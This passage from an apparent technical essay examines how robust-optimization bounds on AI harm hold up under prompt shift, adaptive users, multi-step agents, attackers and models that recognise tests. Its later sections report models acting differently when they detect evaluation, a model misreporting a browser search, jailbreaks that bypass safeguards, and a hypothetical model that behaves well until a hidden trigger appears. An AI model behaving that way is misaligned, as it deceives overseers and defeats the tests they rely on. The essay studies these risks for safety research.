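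On every attention head of GPT-2 small, Ataei's bound was tighter than the one from linear bound propagation, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. This helps because a large bound can mean either that the model is fragile or that the bound is loose. But the certificate covers only one head at a time, and GPT-2 small has 144 heads as well as other layers.

Errors in the calculation can also invalidate a certificate. A common algorithm for finding how much a matrix amplifies its input approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early underestimates the Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues describe how a formal check of one image certifier found exploitable flaws. In one demonstration, the flawed code certified 98.42% of test images as robust, but attacks within the certified distance succeeded far more often than would be possible if those certificates were valid.

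### How much real prompts shift

Without a trustworthy constant, a developer might hope to choose the radius from experience. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) provides some of the best evidence about how prompts change. It uses the opening prompt and response from conversations classified as English in WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI models that people shared in exchange for free access between April 2023 and May 2024.

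They divided the data by date into 12 equal buckets, which they call months. They also grouped users by when each first appeared and how often each sent prompts, treating each IP address as one user. For geography, they chose nine places, including California, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo. This gave 192 pairs of training and deployment conditions.

For each pair, they compared two versions of the same base model. The mismatched version was trained on prompts and responses from the training condition, and the matched version on data that included the deployment condition. Both then answered 100 new prompts from the deployment condition, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. They report training 81 models, using 27 mismatched training sets and three base models (Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 at 7B and 14B).

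They also measured how far the prompts had shifted, mainly with MAUVE, which clusters the embeddings of two text samples and compares how common each cluster is in each sample. Scores range from close to 0 for samples with almost no overlap to close to 1 for samples from the same distribution.

| Type of shift | Pairs | MAUVE similarity | Mismatched model lost | Mismatched model won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
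| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Region | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| Random split | 72 | 0.96 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

Prompts clearly shift, both between user groups and over time. The shift between user groups was smaller than the shift over time, but the mismatched models lost about twice as often. The user-group shift was also smaller on the study's other three measures, which are based on embeddings, word overlap and how well a model predicts the prompts, so none of them ranked the shifts correctly by the damage they did.

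A rough calculation can use one minus the MAUVE score as the distance and the matched model's lead, in percentage points, as the damage. User groups have a distance of 0.39 and a lead of 85 points. A straight-line bound that covers them would allow a lead of up to 101 points at the distance measured for time, where the actual lead was 7. A single radius in these units would therefore be either too small for one kind of shift or far too pessimistic for another.

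The distance was more informative within a single kind of shift. Both the measured shift and the loss rate tended to rise as the gap between training and deployment months grew. Prompts from Tokyo and California were unusually similar, with a MAUVE score of 0.54, and the model trained on Tokyo's prompts lost only 77% of its comparisons on California's.

Seegmiller and Preum's overall average loss rate of 73% is the share of comparisons lost. They describe it as a large drop in performance, but a model could lose most comparisons by small margins. They also report no loss rates for random splits, so it is unclear how often a second model with equally suitable training data would lose.

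The design makes the comparison over time easier for the mismatched model. If the mismatched model learns from months 0 to 2 and deployment is month 5, the matched model learns from a sample of months 0 to 5. About half of that sample comes from the same months as the mismatched model's data, and only a sixth comes from month 5. In the comparisons across user groups and regions, all of the matched model's data come from the deployment condition. This could explain part of the difference between 44% and 87%.

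Near-duplicates may also matter, because only exact duplicates were removed and heavy users often sent variations on one template. A matched model may have been trained on templates that reappeared in its test. The responses came from several OpenAI models, so groups could differ in the answers they received as well as in their prompts. The difference between groups would then be partly a conditional shift in the training data, which a distance between prompts cannot detect.

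The results also may not carry over to safety in large assistants. The models were small, and each learned from only 5,000 or 10,000 examples at this stage. GPT-4o judged how well they followed instructions, not how much harm they did, and the dataset excluded conversations marked as toxic. The study is still a warning against setting a radius with whichever distance measure is convenient and assuming that equal distances carry equal risks.

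A developer could set the radius to the largest monthly shift seen so far. If each month's shift is equally likely to be the largest, the next one has a $1/(n+1)$ chance of exceeding all $n$ earlier ones, so with 19 months of records it has a 95% chance of falling within the radius. This assumes that the process producing the shifts stays the same, but a launch in a new country or to a new group of users could change it.

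### Monitoring and moving the centre

The developer can also keep the radius small by updating the centre of the ambiguity set. After release, a team scores a sample of recent outputs and uses that sample in place of the trial log. The set then has to cover only changes that occur after the sample was taken.

The time comparison in WildChat partly tests such updates, since the matched model was trained on more recent data. It won 44% of comparisons and lost 37%, so the update helped modestly. But its training data included prompts from the same month as the test, which a real developer could not have until that month had begun.

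For a safety bound, delay has a direct cost. Suppose the joint distribution of prompts and harm scores changes by at most $s$ per day in total variation. The team scores $m$ independent outputs a day, uses the last $w$ days of scores, and needs $d$ days to process them. The average score is then $d+w/2$ days old when the team uses it. With probability at least $1-\delta$, expected harm at that moment exceeds the measured average by no more than

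$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2mw}}+s\Big(d+\frac w2\Big).$$

With 1,000 scores a day, a delay of 7 days, a drift of 0.001 per day and 95% confidence, the margins are:

| Days of scores used | Sampling error | Allowance for drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.039 | 0.008 | 0.046 |
| 11 | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| 60 | 0.005 | 0.037 | 0.042 |

A window of about 11 days is best here, because a shorter one has too little data and a longer one includes data that are too stale. Scoring more outputs reduces the sampling error but not the 0.007 that the 7-day delay adds. The allowance also keeps growing until the next update.

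This approach needs no distance between prompts and no Lipschitz constant. Fresh scores can also reveal conditional shift. Monitoring the prompts alone would take less work, but the WildChat results show that the size of a shift in prompts can be a poor guide to its effects.

An increase in rare failures takes longer to notice. Suppose serious failures rise from one in 10,000 outputs to two in 10,000. Among 100,000 scored outputs, the developer would expect 10 failures before the change and 20 after it. An alarm set at 16 failures would go off about 5% of the time if the rate hadn't changed, and about 84% of the time if it had doubled. If the developer scores 10,000 outputs a day, collecting that sample takes ten days. An assistant that answers a million prompts a day would produce about 2,000 serious failures in that time, instead of 1,000.

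The developer still has to assume a limit on the daily drift $s$. A limit based on quiet months is too low on the day someone publishes a jailbreak. Faster monitoring shortens the period of exposure but can't guarantee anything about the hours before the first scores arrive. Updating the assistant may itself change what people send next.

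## When the deployment inputs depend on the model

In the standard DRO problem, the developer fixes the ambiguity set before choosing an assistant, so every version faces the same set. But the choice of version affects what people send. Suppose people who want dangerous information soon learn which assistants will provide it. Releasing the permissive version A from the first example then raises the share of disguised dangerous requests from 1% to 6%, in place of ordinary requests, while releasing the careful version B leaves it at 1%. Version A's expected harm becomes 0.09 × 0.02 + 0.06 × 0.50 = 0.0318. The earlier bounds for A were lower, at 0.0268 if 4 points of traffic could move and 0.0293 over a KL ball of radius 0.05. Those bounds were calculated correctly, but releasing A moved the traffic outside both sets.

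### Users who adapt to the assistant

Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this problem performative prediction in 2020. They describe it with a distribution map $\mathcal D$, which gives the distribution of inputs that follows the release of each decision $\theta$. The developer wants to minimise the performative risk:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{X\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}\big[\ell(\theta,X)\big].$$

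The decision appears twice because it affects both the loss on each input and which inputs arrive. In the example, the expected losses are:

| | On the traffic that follows A | On the traffic that follows B |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0.0318 | 0.0068 |
| Version B | 0.0163 | 0.0118 |

The developer should compare each version on its own traffic, where B does better. A developer who instead keeps picking the best version for the latest log will switch back and forth forever, because each version does better on the log collected after the other's release. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex in the decision and the inputs change little enough in response to it. A language model's loss isn't convex in its weights, so this result doesn't cover it. Even when retraining converges, the decision it reaches may not be the best one.

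Finding the best decision requires a forecast of the traffic that would follow each version. Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, allow for errors in that forecast. Around a nominal map $\mathcal D$, they consider every map $\tilde{\mathcal D}$ with

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\tilde{\mathcal D}(\theta),\mathcal D(\theta)\big)\le r\quad\text{for every }\theta,$$

and choose the decision with the lowest worst-case performative risk. If the set contains the true map, this worst case is an upper limit on the true performative risk of every decision, including the chosen one. For one finished assistant, only the forecast for that assistant has to be within $r$ of the truth.

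The ambiguity set now changes with the decision, so a good forecast can make it much smaller. If the developer had predicted that 3% of version A's traffic would be disguised requests, a KL ball of radius about 0.012 around that forecast would cover the actual 6%, and the bound would be about 0.032. A ball around the trial mix would need a radius of 0.059 to cover the same 6%.

The forecast is the weak point. Xue and Sun describe how a developer might assume that users choose the message with the greatest benefit minus the effort of writing it, but misjudge the benefit or the effort. Estimating the map from past releases is also hard, because each release shows the response to only one version. Even if traffic responds linearly to the weights, three releases show its response in at most two of the billions of independent directions in which a network's weights can change. The KL ball also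 excludes any kind of request to which the forecast assigns zero probability.

Wasserstein sets can include such requests. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) centres a decision-dependent Wasserstein ball on the data and proves that repeated robust training converges to a stable point under regularity conditions. Such conditions can be hard to meet. *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization* (2024) criticises an earlier robust method for "unrealistic" assumptions about how smoothly the objective and worst-case distributions vary.

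### Conversations and agents that create their own inputs

An assistant also writes part of its own input. By the fifth turn of a conversation, the prompt contains the assistant's four earlier replies, and an agent that edits a file may later read the edited version. Researchers usually model this as a Markov decision process, in which an agent in state $s$ takes an action $a$ and moves to state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$. As Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, each policy has its own occupancy measure, which records how often it visits each state and takes each action there. A log from one version of an assistant may therefore omit situations that another version would encounter.

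In ordinary chat, the effect between successive models may be modest. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations and had a newer model write the next reply. They compared GPT-5.4's rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour on conversations begun with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.4 itself. If the simulation had otherwise matched real use perfectly, the largest error from using the older conversations would have been a factor of about 2.5. Technical mismatches caused larger errors. For example, the simulation underestimated by a factor of 21 how often GPT-5.4 would use the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The experiment covered one reply at a time, whereas an agent may take hundreds of actions that each change what it sees next.

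Small errors can accumulate over such a task. Suppose the developer tests an agent in a simulator, and after any state and action the simulated probabilities of the next state are within $\varepsilon$ of the real ones in total variation. Let $d_t$ be the total variation between the simulated and real distributions of states after $t$ steps. At the start, $d_0=0$. Passing two distributions through the same transition law can't increase the distance between them, and the difference between the two laws adds at most $\varepsilon$, so $d_t\le t\varepsilon$. If the harm at each step is between 0 and 1, the real expected total over $T$ steps exceeds the simulated total by at most

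$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}t\,\varepsilon=\frac{\varepsilon\,T(T-1)}{2}.$$

With an error of one in 1,000 per step, the margins are:

| Steps | Margin on total harm | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.045 | 10 |
| 100 | 4.95 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 499.5 | 1,000 |

Making the task ten times longer makes the margin roughly a hundred times larger. These are worst cases, and an agent that notices and corrects its mistakes may do far better.

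Robust Markov decision processes put the ambiguity set on the transition law. Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published the basic theory in 2005. Each state and action has a set $\mathcal P(s,a)$ of possible distributions for the next state. If $c(s,a)$ is the immediate harm and $V_t(s)$ the lowest worst-case harm from step $t$ onwards, then

$$V_t(s)=\min_a\Big\{c(s,a)+\sup_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V_{t+1}(s')\Big\}.$$

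The developer starts at the last step and works backwards. Each supremum is an ordinary DRO problem with $V_{t+1}$ as the loss, so the formulas for KL and Wasserstein balls still apply.

The backward calculation relies on rectangularity, the assumption that the adversary can choose a distribution for each state and action without restricting its choices elsewhere. The set of possible transition laws is then a product of separate sets, one for each state and action, as a rectangle is the product of two intervals. Without this or a similar structure, the problem is NP-hard in general.

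Rectangularity can make the bound too pessimistic. Suppose an assistant gives two answers to the same user. The first has an expected harm of 0.1 for a novice and 0 for an expert, and the second has 0 for a novice and 0.1 for an expert. The total is 0.1 for either kind of user. But a rectangular set allows the user to be a novice for the first answer and an expert for the second, which makes the worst-case total 0.2. Later researchers relaxed the assumption, for example by linking the adversary's choices for different actions in the same state.

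Language agents also have too many states for this calculation. A state includes the whole conversation and every file the agent can read, so nearly every state is new, and the developer has no data for setting the size of $\mathcal P(s,a)$.

Restricting the agent's actions avoids this problem. If an agent can make at most ten purchases of up to \$50 each, it can't spend more than \$500, whatever the transition law. This is robust optimization over a set of actions small enough for the developer to list. Shorter tasks also help. If a person restores a known state after every ten steps, the margin for the 100-step task falls from 4.95 to 0.45, which is 0.045 for each of the ten segments. These restrictions mean the agent does less or needs more supervision, and they must hold even when the agent tries to get round them.

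### Attackers who choose single inputs

An attacker doesn't send prompts in the proportions found in a log. Suppose a log has 10,000 safe prompts, and only one of them has a harmful rewrite within distance $r$, with a harm score of 1. The type-$\infty$ Wasserstein ball lets every prompt move by up to $r$, but its worst-case average harm is only 1/10,000, because each logged prompt keeps its original weight. A real attacker can pick the one vulnerable prompt and send its harmful rewrite every time. The certificate limits the first of these quantities, while the attacker can obtain the second:

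$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sup_{d(x,x_i)\le r}\ell(x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_i\;\sup_{d(x,x_i)\le r}\ell(x).$$

A bound on average harm can remain true during a successful attack. If attackers obtain dangerous answers to 20 of a day's million requests, and harm is scored from 0 to 1, those answers add at most 0.00002 to the average score. Someone monitoring the average would not notice them.

Developers have made attacks harder without stopping them. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement, reports that the institute's testers could still bypass some protection in every system they tested. Between model generations, the time they needed to find one general way around the safety rules rose from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase. A determined attacker can still spend several hours on this and then share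 the result. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) suggests that worst-case robustness may keep lagging behind average performance, since even superhuman game-playing systems turned out to be highly vulnerable to adversarial opponents.

A bound that holds for every input separately does protect against attackers, however they search. The edit certificates for text classifiers are bounds of this kind, but an attacker can make more edits than they cover. Here too, restricting the outputs gives a stronger guarantee. If a customer-service assistant can only choose among 200 approved answers, and reviewers have checked that none is dangerous in reply to any question, an attacker can't get a dangerous answer with any prompt. An assistant for open-ended questions can't work this way, though its developer can apply such limits to particular actions, such as deleting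 files or sending money.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because something in its input reveals that it is being tested. Suppose each test prompt has a matching deployment prompt that differs only in a small cue, at a distance of 0.01. If the expected harm score is 0 on the test prompts and 0.5 on the deployment prompts, its Lipschitz constant must be at least 0.5/0.01 = 50. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is at most 0.01, yet average harm rises by 0.5. As with the losses that jump, being close to the tested inputs gives no protection. A developer who measured the model's sensitivity only on rewrites that kept the test cue would miss this increase.

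Average harm still can't change by more than the total variation between the test and deployment input distributions. But if every test prompt contains the cue and no deployment prompt does, the total variation is 1, and the bound allows any change in average harm. The same inequality implies that a good test would need inputs distributed like those in deployment. If the two distributions were identical, the model couldn't behave differently on average, because nothing in its inputs would distinguish testing from deployment.

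Current tests are far from that ideal. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify complete records of its own behaviour as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each kind of traditional evaluation as tests, but only 5.38% of those from real use. The total variation distance between each kind of evaluation and real use is therefore at least 0.989 − 0.054 = 0.935. The clues in the model's stated reasoning were mostly obvious ones, such as exam-style questions.

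Other models can do this too. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models in *EvalDetectBench* to separate tests from real use in 746 transcripts. Each model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of three leading developers did better than its predecessors. Some of the signal came from the style of the model that had written the transcript.

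A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is in one. In the alignment tests Williams and colleagues used, GPT-5.2 stated in its reasoning that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. The rate can be much higher for newer models. In a pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). That figure doesn't show how often the model concluded that it was being evaluated, or whether it then acted differently. The institute's own post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), says that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

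A model can also recognise a test without saying so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, could partly separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activations of six open-weight models. The models' written output showed no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of cases, and the internal signal barely predicted which outputs would show it. That signal may partly reflect differences in style between benchmark questions and ordinary chat. Still, developers shouldn't treat the lack of any sign in the output as evidence that a model is unaware. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the same warning about its own measurements.

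### When recognition changes behaviour

Evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activations to suppress its stated awareness of being tested. In some cases, the model then became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. It also cites another in which such changes had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reports that a study of 25 models found a compliance gap of more than 1% in only five.

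These results are compatible because the studies used different models, tasks and ways of changing awareness. But a small effect in open-weight models is weak evidence about the newest systems, which are better at recognising tests. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had a judge model score how strongly internal signs of test awareness were connected to what the model did. The score indicated a link to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. The pseudonymous writer cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says little about whether test awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

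A safety bound depends heavily on whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose 10,000 test outputs contain no serious failure. If the model behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test, the rule of three gives a failure rate of at most 0.03%. Now suppose it recognises 96% of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 400 outputs are informative, and the bound rises to 3/400, or 0.75%. Even this assumes that the 400 unrecognised tests are otherwise typical of real use.

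One remedy is to make the tests more realistic. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 continue real conversations, three measures of test recognition stayed within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in actual use. For coding agents, which need tools and files, they had another model simulate the tools' responses. When that model had the original conversation, the right version of the code and records of past tool use, a detector mistook its simulations for real interactions 49.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Another detector, or the model under test, might still find a cue that this one missed, so the result doesn't prove that the test and deployment distributions are the same.

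Realistic tests still miss rare failures and new uses. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Williams and colleagues also warn that new tools or world events can change what people ask, so old conversations may not represent the next deployment.

Another response is to keep training the model on the inputs it receives in deployment. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) argues that continued training can maintain an upper bound on errors after release. The developer can then use real inputs instead of simulating them. This approach suits low-stakes work, where a few mistakes are acceptable before further training corrects the model, but it doesn't protect against a first mistake that is irreversible.

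### Inputs that no training adversary can produce

When failures are irreversible, adversarial training should ideally find every dangerous input before release. In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that it will probably leave some failures undiscovered, however long the search lasts.

In Christiano's illustration, finding the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds. A year of searching finds the first 23 failures, and a second year finds only one more. The world after release is far more complex than the training process, so it may produce inputs that the search would never have reached.

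Some inputs may be impossible for the adversary to produce. Suppose a model behaves well unless its prompt contains the prime factors of a particular very large number. Checking the factors takes one multiplication, but finding them may be beyond anyone's computing power during training. If a later advance lets someone find and publish them, users can send the prompt that the adversary could not. Real triggers might be less exact, such as a large body of consistent news from after the model's release, which is hard to fake in advance.

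In DRO terms, the ambiguity set may contain a dangerous input that no feasible search finds, so the estimated worst case looks fine when the true one is bad. Making the set larger doesn't help the search find that input. Simulating deployment from old conversations doesn't help either, because they can't contain information that didn't exist when they took place.

This matters most if a model has a reason to behave well only during training. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, which builds on Christiano's ideas, describes a model that appears aligned so that training doesn't alter its real objective. Such a model could do well on every available training input but misbehave when it sees convincing evidence that training is over. Christiano's argument shows only that a failed search wouldn't rule out such a model, not how likely ordinary training is to produce one.

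Christiano proposed several ways to make the adversary's task easier. One is to let the adversary change some of the model's internal computation. It could then put the model into the internal state that the prime factors would cause, without having to find the factors. If the model behaved acceptably in every state the adversary could create, and those included every state that real inputs could cause, then no real input could trigger a catastrophe.

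This replaces an ambiguity set of inputs with one of internal states, whose size is again hard to choose. A set that is too small may leave out the dangerous state, while one that is too large includes states that no input can cause, so even a safe model may fail the test. Developers would also need a way to recognise a catastrophic response in a situation that nobody can fully construct.

Christiano also hoped that researchers could find such failures by studying the model's internals. Competent misbehaviour needs abilities the model developed in training, so it probably uses parts of the network that are active on training inputs, including any part that checks whether the dangerous condition holds. Researchers might detect that check without ever encountering the condition. But Christiano warned that repeatedly training away the failures developers can understand may leave the model with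 failures that are too hard for them to understand.
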